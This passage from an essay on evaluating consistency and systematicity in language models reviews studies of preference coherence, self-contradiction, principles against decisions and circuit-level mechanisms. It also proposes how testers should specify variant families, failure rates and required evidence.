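Another of their tests checks a model's judgments against its own output, so it needs no human standard. The model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged it in a separate conversation. In a related test, the model wrote a new question on a topic where it had already answered correctly, wrote a right or slightly wrong answer to it, and graded that answer. The published scores run from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for chance. Halving them gives the share of cases in which the model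 contradicted itself.

| Model | Own examples | Own answers to related questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

The two reasoning models at the bottom almost never rejected their own examples, but they did worse than GPT-4o on the related questions. So a low rate of self-contradiction in one test doesn't mean a model is consistent in general. Some disagreements in the second column may have occurred because a model trying to write a wrong answer wrote a right one by accident. Others are clear failures. For example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong.

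### Whether models have coherent preferences

The best-known claim that systematic order emerges in language models is about their values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required them to reply with "A" or "B". They presented each pair many times in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

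They call preferences coherent if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is clearly indifferent, and if the preferences never run in a circle, such as preferring a kayak to a parrot, the parrot to a horse and the horse to the kayak. In Queloz's terms this is closer to consistency than to coherence, because a ranking can be free of circles without including a reason for any of the preferences.

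To test whether one ranking could account for all the choices, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. They assumed that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\Phi(d)$. Here $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, and $d$ is the gap between the two averages, scaled by the variances:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

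If the average is 1 for $x$ and 0 for the alternative, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Such a ranking predicted choices not used to fit it better for more capable models. These models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had them in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

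Later work confirms that rankings fit models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices by seven recent models. Qwen3.5-9B did as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so size may no longer make much difference on this test. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which let models choose between real tasks, again found that more capable models are more coherent. It also cites Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. A model can therefore have an orderly ranking of outcomes that makes little difference to its work.

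### What happens when the model may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from some of these rankings that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison among 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to favor one country in each comparison, it again favored some countries overall. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time.

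Both results can be correct. A model that is indifferent between all countries has coherent preferences, so Khan and colleagues' finding is no evidence against coherence. The conflict is over what the forced choices reveal.

Mazeika and colleagues had considered the possibility that a model is indifferent between two outcomes. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked the option labelled "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. They concluded that models express indifference by always picking "A", much as a shopper may always take the left of two identical tins without valuing it more. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a tie. But it cannot remove a slight lean towards one outcome that appears in both orders, and the unequal value that models place on lives seems to be a lean of this sort.

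However, the neutral answer is also the one a developer would want the model to give. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked directly. A lean towards some countries could still matter if the model had to allocate something scarce and could not answer "no preference". A rating scale can't show whether it would matter, so the finding about lives is best read as applying only to forced choices until someone tests it in decisions with consequences.

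The two groups also seem to disagree about how much a question's format affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typos and relabelled the options, and the rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

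The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues correlated whole rankings, and a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the answers equally. If a model's ratings go from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though every answer has changed. They also averaged out the effect of order, which Khan and colleagues set out to measure. Mazeika and colleagues' method can reliably show which of two outcomes a model ranks higher, but Khan and colleagues' is more relevant to a user who asks a question once and gets a single answer rather than an average.

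*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a single experiment on investment choices to distinguish coherence about the economic content of a choice from indifference to irrelevant features, such as an option's position on the menu. Models that were sensitive to position also tended to be sensitive to which other options were available.

### Whether a ranking extends to new cases

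A ranking that fits a model's past choices may still predict new ones poorly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making one option gradually better. For example, one outcome is "a city cleans up its river so that fish return". In a better version, people swim in the river, and in a still better one, they drink from it. Anyone who prefers the original to a new library should prefer the better versions to the library too.

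They built 100 such ladders, each with seven rungs, from outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, and kept only ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, confirmed. They then compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If $p_t$ is how often the model chooses rung $t$ over a given alternative, it passes when

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7.$$

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
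|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the largest was not the most coherent. The second result need not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who tested models ranging from very weak to the best of early 2025. Coherence could rise steeply over that range and then level off among fairly capable models.

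One small dip is enough to fail the test, and seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. But a flat line passes, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. A model that reasons may also become more decisive, choosing the alternative over every low rung and every high rung over the alternative, which leaves little room for dips. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measure the overall trend.

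In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), eight models could maximise their points or give weight to a competing consideration, whose intensity varied. The intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. Models may still be consistent in some of the other 25, because a model that takes the points at every intensity has a stable preference.

### Principles on paper and in use

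Developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A principled model would apply these documents in the same way to similar cases. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Mind the Gap*. They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, that other researchers had drawn from the two documents. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted.

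When models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, their stated ranking of values often differed from the ranking implied by their decisions. The two rankings matched much better when models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The forced choices had apparently produced an order among values that the models did not really rank, and only firm preferences carried over to the dilemmas.

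When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero for many of them. This is weak evidence that their principles don't affect their choices, because some models declined so often that few decisions remained to compare. A value pluralist would say that "it depends" is often the right answer, but a hospital can use that answer only if the model can also identify what it depends on and apply that to the next patient.

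Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This had an erratic effect on how well its decisions matched the ranking, and the Claude models followed their stated rankings less closely than before. They cite earlier work in which such instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. A model that can state its principles may still be unable to decide by them, at least when there are many.

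Queloz also asks for more than a matching ranking. A model could favour truthfulness over privacy in 70% of dilemmas and still choose between them arbitrarily in each one. To test whether it treats like cases alike, an evaluator would have to compare pairs of dilemmas that differ only in irrelevant details.

Models sometimes answer inconsistently because the principles they were given are flawed. Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jifan Zhang and others wrote scenarios that set the values in documents stating such principles against each other. They found contradictions and ambiguities in the documents, and models trained on the same document often behaved differently. Where models disagreed most, the document usually had a problem. A model that answers inconsistently in those cases may be following its instructions as well as possible.

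OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published in October, sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI made faithfulness the foundation and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. The document is now more parsimonious and more clearly structured, but this may not make the models more principled. A few broad values leave more to interpretation than many narrow rules, and a model may interpret them differently in different conversations.

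### Gaps and the number of principles

None of these experiments directly measures comprehensiveness or parsimony. Mazeika and colleagues come closest to measuring comprehensiveness with their finding that larger models have firmer preferences over more pairs of outcomes. But their method required models to choose on every question, which hides gaps. When Mahajan and colleagues stopped requiring a choice, the share of neutral answers to the abstract questions ranged from 48% to 100%, depending on the model. A model can also have firm preferences without covering a subject fully. For example, it might have a clear preference between any two treatments on a list but never mention the one that a patient needs.

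Mazeika and colleagues' formula describes the choices between all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes with only 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome. The ranking is parsimonious in that sense, but the numbers are not principles, because they contain no reason for ranking one outcome above another. For example, each country has its own curve relating the number of lives to their utility, whereas under the principle that all lives count equally, a single curve would be enough for every country.

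Measuring parsimony properly would require collecting a model's justifications and counting the principles they rely on. Such a count would expose what Queloz calls the "If you don't like my principles, I have others" problem. A model could pass every check on its verdicts and still have this problem if it gave the same verdict twice for unrelated reasons. Asking for reasons may also make the verdicts less stable. When Khan and colleagues required models to explain themselves before rating job applications, some ratings of the same applications shifted sharply.

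### How training affects consistency

The text that models learn from contains contradictory claims, and predicting it well requires being able to continue either side of an argument. Later training usually rewards single answers. In simplified form, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $r$ the reward. Each reward depends on one prompt and one answer, so nothing in the formula penalises a model for telling one user yes and another no.

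Such training can still produce consistency indirectly. True answers to factual questions can't contradict each other, so a model that gets more of them right will contradict itself less. This may be why paraphrasing the questions lowers leading models' scores so little on tests with agreed answers. Questions of value often lack agreed answers, so raters have to use their discretion. Mahajan and colleagues point out that raters must choose between conflicting principles when the written rules are unclear. If raters choose differently, the model learns from both choices.

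Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent without retraining the model. Their program asked it a question along with logically related ones, then replaced its forecasts with nearby values that were consistent with each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, such as negation and paraphrase, and repeating the procedure helped further. But it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

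Correcting a model's forecasts with a consistency check did not guarantee that the corrected forecasts would pass the same check. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first forecast against the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second against the third gives about 65%, so the corrected forecasts still disagree.

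Retraining can create orderly preferences, at least in a narrow field. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports training an open model to make investment choices with one of two specified attitudes to risk. Its later choices closely matched the specified attitude, even on menus not in the training data. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced its political bias and that the effect carried over to new scenarios. Both experiments show that training can change a model's preferences, but neither shows that order in one field spreads to others.

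Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders to reward coherence, and cite other researchers who already train models for consistency to make them resist flattery and attempts to get around their safeguards. But a model could avoid contradicting itself, and so score well, by answering 50% to every forecasting question or "it depends" to every dilemma. Training therefore also has to reward accurate and informative answers.

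### Whether the hard challenge is still unmet

Queloz wrote in 2025 that language models still show their limitations when their explanations conflict with the facts or with their other answers, or rest on too many principles. Parts of this criticism apply less to better models. They rarely change a factual answer when the question is paraphrased, and when forced to choose between outcomes, they hardly ever prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

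In mathematics, models working with a proof checker have arguably met the challenge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 is a huge body of connected claims, all derived from a few axioms, as in Euclid's geometry. But the checker rejects every step that does not follow. Medical advice and lending have no comparable checker, so the model itself would have to notice that its answers conflict.

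The best evidence that models have some disposition to do this is that reasoning made each of the GPT-5.4 models more coherent on the ladders, without anyone telling them which answers to correct. Yet the best of them still failed a quarter of the time, and within one conversation a model can't compare its answer with those it has given to other users. Models still don't meet Queloz's challenge on questions of value, or wherever no outside program enforces order. It is hard even to tell how far they are from parsimony, because testing their verdicts doesn't show how many principles lie behind them.

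## How to specify the systematicity an evaluation should demand

Whether it matters that a model contradicts itself or relies on too many principles depends on what people use it for. Queloz therefore thinks we should ask which model has to serve which function of systematisation for which people, not whether AI should be systematic. The function matters most because it determines which dimensions of macrosystematicity a model needs. A companion chatbot needs little more than consistency, but a model that teaches trigonometry also needs parsimony, because pupils remember a few principles better than many.

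No single standard of systematicity would work for every model. The strictest would require every model to serve all five functions for every conceivable person. But explanations rely on concepts and assumptions that the audience shares, and a wider audience shares fewer of them. Such a model would also be tiresome to talk to if it derived every remark from first principles. The loosest standard would require nothing, even of a model that advises judges. A standard in between would either require principles and exclude an accurate tumour detector that outputs only a score, or not require them and admit a model that decides benefit claims arbitrarily.

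Queloz's three parameters settle what to demand, but a tester who wants to find out whether a model meets the demand has to specify four more things:

- the family of variants over which the model's performance should hold
- what the model saw in training
- the kind of evidence required, which may be behaviour, mechanism or explicit reasons
- the failure rate that users can tolerate.

The tester should also say whether the model runs alone or in a harness, since the results can differ.

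### Choosing the variants

A test needs some changes to the question that should not affect the answer, such as giving a benefit claimant another name, and some that should alter it in a known way, such as raising the claimant's income above the legal limit. A model that rejects every claim would pass a test that only changes names.

An average over many kinds of change can hide a model's failures on the kind that matters. *FormInv* (2026) reports that when mathematical statements were reworded by reversing a comparison, as from $\sqrt{x} \ge 0$ to $0 \le \sqrt{x}$, Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o failed 10% of the time when a definition replaced a term, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime". Testing longer questions does not replace testing varied ones, since Qi and colleagues found that models did much worse on TranSGrid even at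 familiar lengths.

### Does success on one question go with success on its variant?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is that capacities come together, and overall accuracy does not measure this. A better measure is the chance that a model gets a variant right, given that it got the original right:

$$P(V \mid O) = \frac{P(O \text{ and } V)}{P(O)}.$$

The tester compares this with $P(V)$, the model's overall success rate on variants. In an invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions like "Does John love Mary?" about short stories, along with variants that reverse the names.

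| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 600 |
| Only the original right | 80 | 200 |
| Only the variant right | 30 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 170 | 50 |
| Overall success on variants | 75% | 75% |
| Success on variants whose original was right | 90% | 75% |

Both models get 80% of the originals and 75% of the variants right. For model A, success on an original raises the chance of success on its variant by 15 points, to 90%. For model B, it makes no difference. Since the claim is that having either capacity brings the other, the tester should also calculate how much success on a variant raises the chance of success on its original. Model A gets the original right in 96% of the cases where it gets the variant right, compared with 80% overall.

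A high figure does not prove that the model reuses parts. Model A might get both questions about a story wrong because the story is long. To check this, the tester can pair each original question with the variant of a different question that is about equally hard. If success on the original also predicts success on that variant, shared difficulty explains the result.

The measure is also not very useful for a model that gets 98% of variants right, because success on the original can then raise the rate by at most two percentage points. For such models, starting with the failures and checking whether they fall into related groups is more informative.

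### Success on a whole family

A single model's average score can also be ambiguous. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) notes that a model with 50% accuracy on reordered multiple-choice questions might get the same half of the questions right in every order, or might have a 50% chance of getting each question right in any given order. The paper therefore proposes counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

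The same idea works for any family of variants. If a model gets each item right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $k$ items in a family right with probability $p^k$. With invented figures of 95% per item and ten variants, this is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A model that seems reliable would make at least one mistake in four out of ten families. To get 95% of the families entirely right, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each item.

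A model's errors may not be independent. Suppose each family has ten items and the model gets 95% of items right. If it gets each family either all right or all wrong, 95% of families are entirely right. If no family contains more than one error, only 50% are, which is the lowest possible share. The tester therefore has to measure success on families directly.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this for 18 current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Every model attempted each task six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four tasks in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

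| Model | Single answers right | Whole families right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Errors on the four tasks in a family were nearly independent. On average, Gemini 4 Carbon got a task right four times in a row 93.8% of the time. With independent errors, it would have passed 77.4% of the families, close to the actual 80.5%. In most of the families that a leading model failed, it had trouble with only one of the four tasks.

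This looks like the patchy ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of a mind without shared parts, but there are other explanations. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and some pictures may be harder to make out than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than the others. Repeating each task helps to distinguish gaps in ability from occasional slips, because a persistent failure is better evidence of a gap. On average, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from tasks it sometimes got right.

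Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the figures also don't measure error rates in everyday use.

### What zero failures in $n$ trials permits one to conclude

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them later. Suppose its true failure rate is $q$. The chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

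$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After only ten, the rate could still be as high as 26%. Establishing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the tester allows one. The tester should fix these numbers in advance to avoid the temptation to keep testing after a failure until the figures look acceptable.

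Kelly and colleagues estimated that most models in their test had a 100% chance of solving at least one task in each of the 136 families. Using a slightly more cautious formula, they conclude that the true figure for such a model lies between 97.3% and 100%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle. Ten versions of one benefit claim are not independent trials if the same error would make a model get them all wrong. If a model makes no mistakes on 30 families of ten versions each, its 300 correct answers may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. Its failure rate for families could still be almost 10%.

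### Asking the model for its rule

Vegner and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they are claiming behavioural systematicity, representational systematicity or both. Those who claim only behavioural systematicity should justify why their test requires it. Those who claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn must also examine representations. Researchers who control a model's training can also look at how fast it learns. If concepts combine freely, the amount of data a systematic learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts, while the amount an unsystematic learner needs should grow exponentially.

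Explicit rules are another kind of evidence. Xu and colleagues have a model write a program that reproduces a set of examples, and the program shows what rules the model inferred from them.

But the quality of a model's rule doesn't always match the accuracy of its answers. Xu and colleagues also showed models half of the examples and asked for the answers to new ones. In the easiest version, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every new question correctly, but its programs scored 65 out of 100 for compositionality. In a harder version, QwQ-Plus scored 23 for its programs and answered 10% of the questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero and answered 53% correctly. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated.

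A stated rule can also fit every example and still be wrong. In *INDUCTION* (2026), models had to find a logical formula that was true in some small worlds and false in others. Many formulas can do this without matching the intended concept in new worlds, and some are needlessly long. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate, 82.5%, but this fell to 73% when formulas much longer than the intended one did not count.

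A tester who relies on stated rules should apply each rule to new cases, compare the results with the model's answers, and penalise rules that are longer than necessary.

### Showing that one mechanism serves the whole family

Interpretability research can justify predictions about untested variants. If a model handles every tested variant through the same mechanism, there is some reason to expect it to handle the next one too. Success on ten variants is weak evidence that the model will handle an eleventh if it uses a separate mechanism for each. Researchers who find a mechanism therefore have to show which variants the model uses it for.

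They often describe mechanisms as circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that does nearly as well on a task as the whole network when the rest is disabled. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined how a small Gemma model adds two numbers. Sun divided the problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number. For each kind $s$, the importance of a connection $e$ is the average change in the performance measure $L$ when it is disabled:

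$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{-e}$ the model without the connection, $x$ the problem and $y$ its answer. Sun then compared the rankings of connections by importance. They differed between problems with the longer number first and problems with the longer number second. Swapping the numbers also changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, though it never changes the sum.

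Different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a sequence of words, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. When the researchers tested each circuit on the words used to find the others, they found no reliable evidence of different computations. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing importance rankings, as Sun did, is therefore only a first step, although the difference in accuracy makes it more likely that the Gemma model treats the two orders differently.

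The opposite mistake is to find one circuit for a whole dataset and conclude that there is one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A single circuit recovered 92% of a Llama model's performance on the addition problems and 70% on the box questions. Yet a circuit extracted from the addition problems alone was useless for the box questions, so the single circuit had combined two mechanisms.

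A transfer test avoids both mistakes. The researcher extracts a circuit for one variant of a task and checks whether it works on another, then does the same in reverse. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 such pairs, in three models.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit worked on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the circuits did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

Transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two merely overlap. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list recovered 93% of performance on first objects but only 27% on eighth objects. So a researcher who finds a mechanism for answers about the start of a list should not assume that it also explains answers about the end.

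### Three specifications

The table specifies what three models would have to show. The failure rates are invented.

| | Tumour detector | Assistant that drafts benefit decisions | Research model that proposes hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rely on it | Radiologists | Claimants, officials and judges | Scientists |
| Main function | Epistemological | Critical | Hermeneutic and epistemological |
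| Dimensions | Consistency and comprehensiveness | Consistency, principledness and coherence | Coherence, principledness, parsimony and comprehensiveness |
| Changes that should not matter | Scanner, brightness, printed labels | Name, wording, order of the facts | Names of variables, units, order of the data |
| Changes that should matter | Presence of a tumour | Income, family size, legal exceptions | Removal of a key observation |
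| What to find out about training | Which hospitals and scanners supplied the images | Whether it included the test cases | Whether it included the data or a published answer |
| Evidence | Behaviour, checked against biopsies | Behaviour, explicit reasons, and proof that the reasons determine the decision | Explicit reasons and a stated rule, tested on new data |
| Tolerated failures | Changes that should not matter hide at most 2% of the tumours it had found | At least 99% of ten-version families entirely right | At most 1% of cited observations misreported; most hypotheses may be wrong |

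A radiologist wants to know whether to accept the detector's result. Biopsies are better evidence of this than a list of principles, so the specification doesn't require principledness or parsimony. It does require comprehensiveness, because a detector that works on most patients may miss tumours in dense tissue. It also needs to require accuracy as well as consistency, because a detector that never finds anything is perfectly consistent. To confirm the 2% limit, the hospital would need about 150 tumours that the detector finds in every harmless version of the scan. Evidence of a shared mechanism becomes valuable if the hospital buys a new scanner and can't wait to collect 150 more tumours.

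The benefits assistant has power over people who can't inspect it, so it must apply the same principles to everyone and show that it does. Parsimony matters less, because the law fixes the number of rules. With ten versions in each family, the 99% requirement means that each version must be right about 99.9% of the time if errors are independent. Confirming this takes about 300 families, or 3,000 drafts, without a mistake. The assistant must also give explicit reasons, but these aren't enough, because they may not be what determined the decision. Testers can check whether they were by changing details such as the claimant's name or by intervening on the model's activations.

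The specification must also cover cases that the assistant refers to an official. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63% to 67.4%. An office might reasonably accept some referrals, but it should limit them so that an assistant can't pass by deciding only the easy cases.

The research model can be wrong much more often, because scientists will test its hypotheses before anyone relies on them. Its hypotheses don't have to be consistent with each other, since two rivals may both deserve a test. But each one must be internally consistent and should connect many observations through few principles, or scientists will learn little from it. It hardly matters how the model came up with a hypothesis, but it is very important that the observations it cites are real.

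### Unknown training data and published tests

Nobody outside the developer can say exactly what a large model was trained on, which limits some claims about the model more than others. Whoever claims that a model handles new combinations must know which ones are new. This may require testing with invented words or facts from after the model's training, or training a small model for the purpose. An office that only wants correct benefit decisions doesn't need to know what the model was trained on, provided that its test cases are a fair sample of the applications it receives. For this purpose, it is fine if the model's decisions are correct because it was trained on many similar applications, but the office can't conclude from the test that they will still be correct when the law changes.

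Developers can train a model on a published test, so Kelly and colleagues published 28 of their families and kept the other 108 private. A tester can also publish the method for generating variants and draw new ones for each evaluation. Training on the method may still raise scores, but a model that then succeeds on every new variant has gained a real ability. That success is still weak evidence about other families, as MLC's failures on rules of unfamiliar length show.

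### Human mistakes and justified exceptions

People would fail some of these standards. On the tasks in Kelly and colleagues' final test, human raters were right 90.8% of the time. Each rater saw only one version of each task and had one attempt at it. If their errors were independent across versions, they would get all four versions of a task right only 68% of the time.

Goodale and Mascarenhas note that someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because of an unpleasant experience with a person of that name, and still be perfectly able to understand it. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should allow for similar slips, but a claimant needs the decision to be right.

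An evaluation may also need to demand more of a model than of each official it assists. Twenty officials have different weaknesses, so a claimant whom one of them misjudges may do better with another. If the same model drafts every decision, everyone with the same unusual circumstances gets the same mistake, possibly on appeal as well. Human accuracy is also an awkward benchmark, because Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tend to do badly on different tasks, with people doing best on pictures and models doing worst on them.

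A strict demand for consistency can also penalise a model for correct answers. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that "good" contributes something different to different phrases. A translation test that required the idiom "kicked the bucket" to follow the pattern of "kicked the ball" would mark down the better translation. Benefit law has exceptions too. In an invented country, for example, an income limit might not apply to foster carers. The assistant should then treat a foster carer differently from an otherwise identical claimant, and a test that expected the same decision for both would reward it for ignoring the law.

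The remedy is to work out the right answer for each variant separately and have experts check that the variants mean what the tester intended. In *FormInv*, every model appeared to fail at least 19% of the time when the rewording changed a phrase such as "if and only if". An audit found that 7 of the 15 items in this group were faulty, and without them the rate was about 11%. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families after a similar check because the task was ambiguous, the reference answer was wrong, or the variants had changed the task.

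The test should also include exceptions, since models can fail by overlooking them. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle even though a crucial detail was different. The benefits assistant could make the same mistake by refusing a foster carer because nearly everyone else with that income is refused. A fair test would therefore include the foster carer, the same person without the foster child, and the same foster carer with a different name. It would require a different decision only for the person without the foster child.
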